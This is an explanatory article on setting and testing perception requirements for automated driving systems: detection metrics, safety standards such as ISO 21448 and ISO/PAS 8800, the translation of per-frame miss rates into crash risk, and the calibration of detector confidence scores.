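# When perception is good enough for a self-driving car: confidence thresholds, human-level performance and false-positive limits

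## What a perception model reports and how it can be wrong

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together drive a car in place of a human. Its developer specifies the roads, weather conditions and speeds it is designed for, which are called its operational design domain (ODD). Perception is the part of the ADS that detects what is around the car. A perception model, trained on labelled examples, converts raw data from cameras, radars and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with their positions and classes. The ADS uses this list to plan the car's next move.

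The list is sometimes wrong, so someone has to decide when its errors are rare and harmless enough for public roads. The developer defends that decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that the safety standards of the time mostly left the design of perception tests to the manufacturer. The safety case therefore depends heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to count as an error.

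### From the pedestrian to the brakes

*nuScenes*, a public dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, gives an idea of what a self-driving car's sensors deliver. The cars that collected it had six cameras each taking 12 images a second, five radars, and a lidar that swept a full circle 20 times a second and reached up to 70 m (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019).

The perception model proposes a box around any patch of pixels in a camera image that resembles a pedestrian, and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Usually several boxes land on the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best-scoring one and drops its near-duplicates. Another step then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, and each remaining box is a detection. If the model works in three dimensions, the detection is a cuboid with a centre point, width,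 length, height and heading, plus a class and often a velocity.

A single detection gives the pedestrian's position but not her direction. A tracker therefore links detections from successive frames into a track, from which it estimates her speed and direction. It can maintain the track while a passing van briefly hides her. The planning software uses the track to predict her path and brakes if that path meets the car's.

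The model also has to detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calculates the distance needed for automatic emergency braking at 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The car travels v·t = 3.3 m during 0.4 seconds of processing, then v²/(2μg) = 11.8 m while braking on a slippery road with a friction coefficient μ of 0.3. Rounding both figures up, then adding 4 m because the distance is measured from the rear axle and 2 m as a safety margin, gives 22 m. The model has to detect the pedestrian by the time they are that close.

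A late detection is easy to overlook in a test. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and averaged the scores of five detectors (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*). They estimate that the car needs 25.55 m to stop from that speed on a dry road. With a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average score was close to zero at that distance, and it passed 0.75, the level they required, only within 13.55 m. The detectors did eventually find the sign, so a simple tally of signs found and missed would count this as a success.

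### Errors and how to count them

A miss is a real object that the system does not report. A false detection is a reported object that does not exist or has the wrong class or position. A phantom pedestrian can make the car brake hard with traffic behind it. A wrong class makes the system worse at predicting where the object will go. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) quotes an account of a fatal crash in which the software classed a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, "with varying expectations of future travel path". A wrong position can mean that the system places a pedestrian on the pavement when she is already in the lane.

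Feifel and colleagues divide false detections more finely, into three types: boxes centered on a pedestrian but the wrong size, boxes close to a pedestrian that don't overlap enough, and "ghosts", which have no pedestrian near them. They argue that ghosts disturb driving most, which is plausible, but they tested detectors only on still images, not in a car.

To count these errors, a tester compares the detections with a reference list, often of hand-drawn boxes, and needs a rule for when a detection matches a reference box. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. Feifel and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5 for a match. Suppose the detection and reference boxes for a pedestrian are both 60 pixels wide and 190 high, but one is shifted sideways by 20 pixels.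 They share 40 × 190 = 7,600 pixels and together cover 80 × 190 = 15,200, so the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the match fails. The tester then counts one false detection and one miss, because the boxes are offset by a third of the pedestrian's width.

Two ratios are calculated from the matches. Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. Suppose five pedestrians are in view and the model outputs six boxes. The boxes with scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 each match a different pedestrian. The boxes with scores 0.70 and 0.20 match no one, and the fifth pedestrian has no box.

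| Confidence threshold | Correct detections | False detections | Misses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Each row is an operating point, meaning the miss rate (one minus recall) and the rate of false detections at one threshold. When the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the model detects two more pedestrians and makes one more false detection. Lowering it further to 0.1 adds no pedestrians, and the model misses the fifth pedestrian at every threshold.

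Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve. In the example, recall rises in four steps of 0.2, at precisions of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8, so average precision is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) = 0.71. Most leaderboards rank models by a similar measure, though the details vary between benchmarks. nuScenes, for example, ignores the part of the curve where recall or precision is below 10%.

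A car with a fixed confidence threshold drives at one operating point, and a score averaged over many thresholds can be a poor guide to performance there. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) therefore gives the raw counts at a score of 0.3 alongside its averages. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors of four designs and ranked them by a standard average, the miss rate over nine settings between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image. They then found the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. The detector with the fewest false detections at its threshold came from the design with the worst average, and it still produced 0.48 per image, or about one for every two images.

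Average precision also ignores how accurate a matched detection is. In tests by Caesar and colleagues, a lidar detector and a camera detector had nearly the same average precision across all classes, 30.5% and 30.4%. But the lidar detector's velocity estimates were off by 0.32 m/s on average, and the camera detector's by 1.55 m/s. People walk at about that speed, so an error that large could make a crossing pedestrian appear to be standing still.

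### What the tester decides

The same model on the same drive can produce very different counts of correct detections, false detections and misses, depending on the mechanism that sorts objects into these categories. In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, Hoss (2023) calls this mechanism a test oracle and lists the choices that go into building one.

Benchmarks use different rules to match detections to real objects. *CenterNet3D* (2020) states that KITTI, an older benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe, requires an overlap (IoU) of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. nuScenes instead measures the distance between box centres on the ground, with tolerances from 0.5 to 4 m, because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slight displacement leaves no overlap. When Caesar and colleagues applied KITTI's rule to detectors on nuScenes, average precision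 for pedestrians dropped to zero. With a 2 m tolerance, the same detectors received scores that could be ranked. However, a detection accepted under that tolerance could still place a pedestrian on the kerb when they are in the lane.

In an example from Hoss, the system detects only the rear end of a truck. The centres of the detected box and the true box lie far apart, so the oracle can record a miss and a false detection, even though the rear end is the part the car behind must not hit. Similarly, a cyclist detected in the right place but labelled "pedestrian" may count as one correct detection with a wrong class, or as a miss plus a false detection. The nuScenes rules never match objects across classes, so they produce the second count.

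Test results also depend on the area that the tester treats as relevant. Under the nuScenes rules, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes them, pedestrians count only within 40 m, and objects that returned no lidar or radar signal do not count at all. This is fair for ranking software, since a lidar algorithm cannot find what the lidar did not register, but it is less reassuring for a car. Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of 50.72 m at 30 mph on wet asphalt with a one-second reaction time, so a car may need to brake for a pedestrian who is too far away to be counted in the test.

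Occlusion affects measured performance as much as anything. On CityPersons, a set of street images with labelled pedestrians, the best published detector that Feifel and colleagues list had an average miss rate of 8.7% on pedestrians who were at least 65% visible and 32.6% on those less visible. Researchers usually quote the lower figure because the benchmark's name for that subset is "reasonable", but the subset can exclude a partly hidden person standing directly in front of the car.

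The reference list also depends on judgement. Annotators following the nuScenes instructions, which Hoss finds clear and detailed, must still use their "best judgment" on some boxes. He concludes that no fully objective definition of these counts is possible, because nobody can fully define what makes something a pedestrian, and he asks testers to publish their choices. Publishing them makes results comparable, but the counts still don't reflect danger. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and the perception model misses one vehicle, which is coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, a range that would suggest good perception.

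### Per frame, per object, per hour

A recall of 75% per frame can mean that the system never detects one of four pedestrians, or that it misses each of the four in one frame out of four. A tracker can fill in the brief gaps in the second case, but it can't recover a pedestrian who is never detected. Caesar and colleagues therefore added two measures for each object, the time until the system first detects it and the longest gap in detection after that. They reason that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

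Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, also score errors in single frames and then combine the scores over each track. For a phantom object, they add up the speed the car would lose because of it. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking it would require. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the levels they had set as critical. The share depends on those levels, but it suggests that most errors in a raw count have little effect on the drive.

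Accident risk is normally measured per hour or per kilometre, and an hour at 20 frames a second contains 72,000 frames. A model that detects a constantly visible pedestrian in 99.99% of them still misses the pedestrian in about seven. Those misses hardly matter if they are scattered over the hour, but seven in a row last about a third of a second, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 3 m. Misses tend to come in a row because the glare or parked van that caused one is still there in the next frame.

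*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates a vehicle's mean time between failures (MTBF) from the misses of an academic detector. The detector's recall was about 90%, which looks respectable in a benchmark table. In 5,040 seconds of driving, 17 frames contained a severe miss, or about 12 an hour. On the pessimistic assumption that the vehicle ahead is standing still and the car is travelling at the speed limit, this gave one failure of the whole vehicle every 1,523 seconds, or about 0.4 hours. The same model's figure for human drivers is 100,000 hours, five orders of magnitude longer. The paper acknowledges that a production car with several kinds of sensor should do much better than the academic detector.

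### Three candidate criteria

A confidence threshold is one of three common criteria for "good enough". It accepts a detection once its score reaches a set value, such as the 0.75 that Vassilev and colleagues want to see before the car is within its stopping distance. The threshold does not show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that detections scored 0.75 are correct three times out of four. It also does not help when the model draws no box around a pedestrian.

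Human-level performance means that the model, or the whole car, does at least as well as a person in the same situation. A model that matches human eyesight on average over a large test set could still miss a pedestrian whom any driver would have seen.

A limit on false detections caps how often the system may report something that is not there. A model that reports nothing would meet this limit. The rate alone also does not distinguish a false detection on the pavement from one in front of a fast-moving car, an objection that Hoss and colleagues record from the earlier literature.

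## Deriving a perception requirement from acceptable risk

Whichever criterion a developer chooses, it needs a numerical threshold based on how much harm is acceptable on the road. The international standard ISO 21448 sets out a way to derive one. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An example of such an insufficiency is a model that fails to recognise a faded stop sign even though the camera works as designed.

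### From acceptable harm to tolerable misses

The developer starts with an acceptance criterion, which sets the level above which the vehicle's overall residual risk is unreasonable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) works through ISO 21448's example of an automatic emergency brake, which must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To calculate this limit, the developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year, and can tighten the result with a safety factor. ISO 21448 also permits criteria without numbers, although according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) it heavily promotes numerical ones.

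The developer then sets a validation target, often a distance to drive, and uses it to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate of A per mile, the chance of driving τ miles without one is e^(−Aτ). Setting that chance to 5% gives τ = −ln(0.05)/A, or about 3/A. A car that drives this far without an event passes, because a car worse than the criterion would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so.

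The perception team needs a performance target, which limits the errors of one element such as perception, because a test distance for the whole car doesn't show how good their model has to be. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" without defining it. They test lidar detectors against limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% on the share of wrong detections, but they don't derive these limits from an acceptance criterion, because they regard that as part of the argument about the whole vehicle.

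The derivation can use two formulas from the standard's annexes. In an invented example, the criterion is at most one collision per 10 million miles caused by the car running a stop sign it had not detected. The validation target would be 30 million miles without such a collision. Not every run stop sign leads to a collision, and this example assumes that crossing traffic is present one time in ten and that the other driver then fails to avoid the car one time in five. The car can therefore run a sign at most once every 10 million × 0.1 × 0.2 = 200,000 miles. If it meets a stop sign every two miles, it passes 100,000 signs over that distance and can miss at most one, so the performance target is a miss probability of 1 in 100,000 per sign.

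Each factor in this chain needs its own evidence. Betschinske and colleagues repeat a warning from elsewhere that the factors can depend on the system itself, since a self-driving car influences which situations it gets into. Where several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, their combined risk has to stay within a single limit. Combining estimates also lowers confidence. If the developer estimates the frequency of signs and the miss probability with 97.5% confidence each, the product is only guaranteed to hold with 95% confidence.

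ISO 26262, the older standard, deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that loses power. The developer rates each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and by how well people can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which sets how strict the safety measures must be. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, found that ISO 26262 states neither the acceptable risk behind these levels nor how far the measures must reduce risk. A developer who follows it gets a set of measures but no figure for how many missed detections are tolerable. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which Salem and colleagues quote, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for an automated driving system.

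ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) covers trained models and other AI elements in production vehicles. It was published in December 2024, and ISO already lists it for revision. It obliges the developer to trace each requirement on the model back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error, and to justify the link. If the model meets a requirement only for some inputs, for instance in clear weather but not in rain, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. The final draft, circulated in August 2024, had 172 pages, of which one or two covered "Metrics, measurements and threshold design".

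### The stop-sign example

In January 2025 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 by Richard Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives requirements for a camera model that detects traffic signs.

He begins with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. He doesn't give the number, but expects an analysis in line with ISO 26262 to supply it. ISO 26262 contains no explicit acceptance criterion, so it is hard to see how that analysis would produce the number without a figure from elsewhere. Dividing the permitted misses by the number of signs the car meets in 1,000 miles gives the tolerable miss probability per sign. With the invented figures above, the car meets 500 signs in 1,000 miles and may miss 0.005 of them.

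The model works frame by frame, however. Hawkins therefore considers the frame rate, the number of frames in which the decision software needs to receive the sign, and the distance the car needs to stop in bad conditions. He arrives at three requirements:

- The model must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
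- The system must place a stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

He explains the reasons for each but doesn't show the calculations behind 95%, 80 m, 99% or 1.2 m.

The requirement on false detections is also ambiguous, so two teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it passes. Hawkins probably means that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign must be free of false detections. At 10 frames a second, that would still allow an average of one false detection every ten seconds. But the wording could also mean that the model must never give a confidence score above 0.99 to a sign that isn't there. A model that detected a nonexistent sign in every frame with a score of 0.98 would meet that requirement.

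### From frames to signs

The 95% requirement doesn't determine how many signs the car misses, because that depends on how the missed frames are distributed. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a car covers 80 m in about six seconds. At 10 frames a second, it captures about 60 frames in that time, so the requirement allows an average of three missed frames per sign.

If errors are independent from one frame to the next, the chance of missing a sign in all 60 frames is 0.05^60, or about 10^−78, so in practice the car would never miss a sign. If errors persist for the whole approach, perhaps because a sign is faded or a branch covers it, the model can detect 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. Its per-frame detection rate is still 95%, but the car runs one stop sign in 20.

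Late detection can be even more common. With Vassilev and colleagues' stopping distance of 50.72 m at 30 mph on wet asphalt, the model has to detect the sign in one of the roughly 22 frames between 80 m and 51 m. If it misses the sign in all of those frames and detects it in the other 38, the car can't stop in time, but the error is only 22 missed frames, compared with 60 for a sign the model misses throughout. A permitted average of three missed frames per sign therefore allows the model to detect up to 3/22 of all signs, or about 14%, too late.

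| Pattern of missed frames, all at 95% detection | Signs missed or detected too late | Number per 1,000 miles (500 signs) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | Practically none | 0 |
| Persistent for the whole approach | 5% | 25 |
| Persistent until the car is 51 m away | 14% | 68 |
| *For comparison: the invented target* | *0.001%* | *0.005* |

The calculation assumes constant speed. A car that slows down for a sign collects more frames at close range, where detection is easiest. These frames raise the average but don't make up for a late detection.

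If errors were independent, the 95% requirement would also be far stricter than necessary. A model that detected the sign in only half of all frames would miss it in all 22 useful frames about once in 4 million signs, well within the target of 1 in 100,000, provided that a single detection is enough to make the car stop. Under a different assumption about errors, the same requirement is thousands of times too lax.

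Independence is the less realistic assumption, because the frames in the stop-sign calculation are only a tenth of a second apart, and Patel and Jung treat even frames half a second apart as dependent.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that a requirement can limit the number of successive errors as well as the average rate. For stop signs, it would be simpler to set the requirement per sign, so that the system must report all but 1 in 100,000 signs before the car is within 51 m of them. Engineers could then choose the frame rate.

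The same difficulty arises between sensors. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 allows a developer to set looser targets for redundant channels only if the channels share no causes of failure or the statistics account for any shared causes. Two independent channels that each miss one sign in 1,000 will both miss the same sign once in a million. If fog makes both channels miss the same signs, that rate rises to one in 1,000.

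### One figure in place of three

Hawkins then replaces his three requirements with a single requirement that the model detect stop signs with a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. mAP is usually average precision averaged over the object classes, so with stop signs as the only class it equals average precision. Hawkins chooses mAP because it combines recall, precision and accuracy of position. He says the developer must justify why 0.90 satisfies the original three requirements, but he doesn't give a justification, and a few simple cases suggest that none is possible.

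Suppose a model detects the sign in 90% of frames, never detects it in the remaining 10%, and makes no false detections. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its average precision is 0.90. The model passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows.

The measure can miss false detections entirely. If every test image contains a stop sign, a model can score a perfect 1.0 and still report a stop sign on every stretch of road that has none. Whether 0.90 limits false detections therefore depends on the share of test images without a stop sign, which the requirement doesn't specify.

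Position is the part of the requirement that average precision measures worst, because it uses the overlap of boxes in the image (IoU), while the requirement is in metres. Suppose the car judges a sign's distance from its apparent size. A box that is 10% too narrow and 10% too short still has an IoU of 0.81, which most benchmarks would accept, but it makes the sign appear about 11% farther away than it is. At 80 m this is an error of about 9 m, more than seven times the 1.2 m limit. IoU can also be too strict. If a sign is 0.75 m wide and the box is the right size but 0.5 m too far to the left, the IoU is only 0.2, although the error is well within the limit.

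Hawkins suggests checking that any IoU too low for the mAP requirement also breaks the distance requirement. The developer needs to know that a model which passes on IoU has accurate positions, but this check would prove only the converse, that a model with accurate positions passes on IoU.

Average precision also ignores how dangerous a miss is. Ceccarelli and Montecchi raise this objection to the usual detection measures in general in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*. In the stop-sign example, a miss at 79 m lowers the score as much as a miss at 52 m, when the car is almost out of room to stop. Average precision is useful for choosing between candidate models, and Hawkins also uses it that way, but the three original limits would still need separate tests.

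### Fog and the competent human driver

The model has to reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. Hawkins defines four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. He asks for data on every viable one. If all of them were viable, his data set of about 52,000 images would provide an average of 30 images per combination, which is less than one for each of its 43 classes of traffic sign. He fills some of the gaps with synthetic images.

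For fog he goes further and asks for a demonstration that the model is at least as capable of spotting stop signs as "a competent human driver". The test adds artificial haze to images and increases it until the model's mAP falls below 0.90. The selected model meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

Hawkins doesn't test people on the hazy images. He also doesn't convert a haze level of 0.5 into a visibility in metres, which would at least allow a comparison with what drivers can see in real fog. The result therefore indicates how much artificial haze the model tolerates, but can't establish whether the model does better or worse than a person in fog.

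The haze limit is still useful because it identifies conditions in which the developer can't rely on the model. Hawkins mentions one response, letting the car drive only up to a certain level of fog. Patel and Jung's results show why such limits need their own test. They set a filter on a lidar detector in clear weather so that, averaged over frames, at most 10% of the detections it accepted would be wrong. The share was 9% in clear-weather test data and 17% in rain. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, and there were too few separate recordings for a statistically conclusive result, but these findings give a developer little reason to assume that the clear-weather figure holds in rain.

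### Working backwards from road deaths

A developer can also start from the rate of deaths caused by human drivers and calculate how many misses would produce the same rate. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk for a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), starts from a US rate of 5.5 × 10^−7 deaths per hour of driving in 2020. He then assumes that a driver makes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour in good conditions, such as a motorway in daylight, and 100 in difficult ones, such as city traffic at night.

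Dividing the death rate by the number of decisions gives a tolerable miss rate of 5.5 × 10^−8 per decision (1 in 18 million) in good conditions and 5.5 × 10^−9 (1 in 180 million) in difficult ones. Lala describes a miss rate of 0.1% to 0.01% as excellent for most machine-learning algorithms. By his calculation, even 0.01% would be about 1,800 times too high in good conditions.

A newer death rate would barely change the tolerable rate, and the other inputs matter much more. The tolerable rate is proportional to the death rate, so if deaths per hour fell by 20%, the tolerable rate in good conditions would go from 1 in 18 million to 1 in 23 million.

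| Change to Lala's calculation for good conditions | Tolerable miss rate per decision |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 18 million |
| Perception may cause only a tenth of the deaths | 1 in 180 million |
| 1,000 critical decisions an hour | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Every frame is a decision, at 10 frames a second | 1 in 65 billion |
| Only one miss in 1,000 is fatal | 1 in 18,000 |

Lala acknowledges some of this. He attributes all deaths in human driving to failures of perception, and points out that the requirement would be stricter if only some of them were. He also suspects that drivers in difficult conditions make a critical decision every few seconds, which would make it stricter still. His model has a single sensor, whereas a car with cameras, radar and lidar has several chances to detect the same person.

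The most doubtful assumption is that every miss kills someone. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models accidents as requiring both a hazard on the road and a failure to respond to it. An overlooked hazard need not cause an accident, because the car may detect it a moment later or the hazard may resolve itself, for instance when the car in front speeds up again. For the open road at higher speeds, the paper sets the average time a hazard stays overlooked at 0.8 seconds, ending in a late detection or an accident. Below 15 m/s, it counts any accident as minor.

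If one miss in 1,000 is fatal, the tolerable miss rate is about 0.0055%, roughly half of the 0.01% that Lala calls excellent. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, but the assumed share of misses that are fatal accounts for nearly the whole gap between Lala's target and the best algorithms.

It is also unclear what the denominator of Lala's rate is. His example of a critical decision is whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or a human being. The system can only miss a person if one is there. If a person is there in one critical decision in 100, the tolerable miss rate per person is 100 times the rate per decision. Benchmarks measure misses per real object, so comparing their results directly with Lala's figures makes the algorithms look worse than they are.

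### Splitting crash risk by situation

Lala's calculation needs one number for how often a miss leads to harm, and no single number fits both an empty car park and a busy junction. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a safety-case template that splits the risk by situation. They were responding to safety cases that leave out the connection between perception performance and crash risk. One earlier template had a top-level claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a bottom-level claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it gave no argument for how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

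Their template starts from the probability of a crash due to misperception and divides it among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. One scenario is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A single missed frame probably does no harm there, but if the model misses an oncoming car over several frames, the automated driving system may conclude that the road is clear and turn. For each pattern, the developer then needs limits on three quantities, which multiply to give its share of the risk:

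crash rate = rate of the scenario × probability of the error pattern in it × probability of a crash given both

The developer next splits the probability of the error pattern by the conditions that affect perception. Suppose the pattern occurs in 1 in 10 million left turns in clear weather and 1 in 100,000 in rain, and that 10% of left turns happen in rain. The overall probability is 0.9 × 10^−7 + 0.1 × 10^−5, or about 1.1 in a million. Rain accounts for more than 90% of it, so further improvements in clear weather would hardly make the car safer.

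In the last step, the developer turns each error pattern into limits on errors in single frames, which the perception team can measure on a test set. For example, the pattern might be that the model misses a vehicle within 20 m in at least 30% of an encounter's frames. As in the stop-sign example, the average error rate per frame is little help in working out how errors cluster. If the model misses such a vehicle in 5% of frames on average, and all encounters last equally long, then at most 0.05/0.30, or one in six, of the encounters can have a miss rate of 30% or more. This bound, known as Markov's inequality, holds however the errors are distributed, but it is far too loose to support a target of one in a million, and a tighter bound requires evidence about runs of errors.

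The template makes the argument easier to check because a reviewer can dispute each factor separately. It assumes that every other part of the system works as designed. The developer also has to show that the list of patterns is complete, because a scenario nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated risk, however common it is on the road.

Burton starts from the model's inputs rather than a list of crash scenarios. He writes the requirement as a contract in which every input that satisfies certain assumptions (such as a pedestrian within a given range and not too heavily hidden) must produce an output that satisfies certain guarantees (such as a bounding box in the right place). No real model does this for every input, so he requires only that the probability of a correct output reach the acceptance criterion. This probability is calculated over the inputs that satisfy the assumptions,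 weighted by how often they occur in the operational design domain.

Nobody knows those weights exactly. A tester can only count failures on a sample, and the count depends on what is in the sample. If a model fails on 1% of clear images and 9% of foggy ones, its failure rate is 5% on a test set with equal numbers of each. It would be 1.2% on roads that are foggy 2% of the time, and 3.4% on a coast that is foggy 30% of the time. Hawkins adds difficult images to his verification set, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often the model fails on an ordinary drive.

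Burton concludes that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough to show that a system meets its acceptance criterion, and that the developer also needs evidence about what causes the errors and how well the rest of the system catches them. For many applications, he expects the safety argument to succeed only if the developer limits what the system has to do, for example by restricting the situations in which it has to work.

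## Choosing a confidence threshold

If a model has more misses or false detections than its target allows, the developer can reduce one kind of error by moving the confidence threshold, which increases the other kind but doesn't require retraining. The right threshold depends on what the scores mean, and detections with a score of 0.9 aren't necessarily correct 90% of the time.

### Where the score comes from

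For each candidate box, a typical detector computes a logit, z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.50 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.90. The function guarantees only that the score lies in this range, not that it is an accurate probability.

Any further meaning has to come from training. A common training rule penalizes the network by −ln(score) for each real object, so lower scores bring larger penalties. With unlimited data, this rule would lead to accurate probabilities. But a large network can learn to classify almost all its training examples correctly, and after that it can reduce the penalty only by making its scores more extreme. Raising a correct score from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. The network makes more mistakes on new images than on training images, but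 its scores stay just as extreme.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Late in training, a 110-layer network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less accurate and its penalty on those images increased.

### Measuring calibration

To check whether a model is calibrated, a tester sorts its detections into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented detections.

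| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Detections with a score of about 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of detections in each bin. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.115, or 11.5%. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 20%.

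A low ECE can hide serious errors. Suppose 80% of the detections scored 0.9 are cars and the rest are pedestrians. If 95% of the car detections and 70% of the pedestrian detections are correct, then 90% are correct overall, so the ECE is zero even though the pedestrian scores are far too high. A calibrated model can also be useless. If 70% of all boxes are correct and every box has a score of 0.7, calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate correct boxes from false ones.

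### Repairing the scores

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, the temperature T, before converting it into a score. The developer fits T on labelled data held out from training. In their best-known test, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

A single temperature isn't always enough to calibrate a detector. In the invented table, a temperature of 2.6 turns a score of 0.90 into the correct 0.70. But it pulls all scores towards 0.5, so 0.30 becomes 0.42, although only 25% of those detections are correct. The ECE falls only from 11.5% to about 9%. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logits. Here, multiplying them by 0.64 and subtracting 0.56 lowers the ECE to about 1%. Isotonic regression is more flexible than either, because it replaces the formula with a rising step function fitted to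 the observed shares of correct detections.

Some researchers build calibration into training instead. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found that simple isotonic regression beat one such method by more than 7 percentage points on COCO, a large set of everyday images.

None of these repairs helps the detector find more pedestrians. If the developer applies the same correction to all boxes, their ranking by score stays the same, and if the developer also adjusts the threshold to match, it discards the same boxes as before. However, the developer can use the corrected scores to calculate risk.

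### Calibration when position matters

Since a detection must also be in the right place to count as correct, *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) takes the position and size of the box into account when correcting its score. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) found considerably larger calibration errors towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb beside the car would appear. Post-processing, such as removing duplicate boxes, also significantly influences calibration, according to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), so developers should check the scores that come out of the whole pipeline.

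*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, then added ten kinds of artificial corruption, such as changes in brightness, without refitting the correction. The table shows the average gap between the confidence score and the share of detections that were correct, weighting each class equally.

| Condition and correction | Camera | Lidar |
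|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, raw scores | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary data, isotonic regression for each class | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Corrupted data, raw scores | 13.0% | 22.5% |
| Corrupted data, isotonic regression for each class | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The correction still helps on corrupted data, but the lidar detector's remaining error is almost four times as large as on ordinary data. Beemelmanns and colleagues say that corrected detectors have about as much error as uncorrected ones on corrupted data. That is true of the camera detector corrected with a single temperature (12.3%), but it greatly understates the benefit of isotonic regression fitted to each class.

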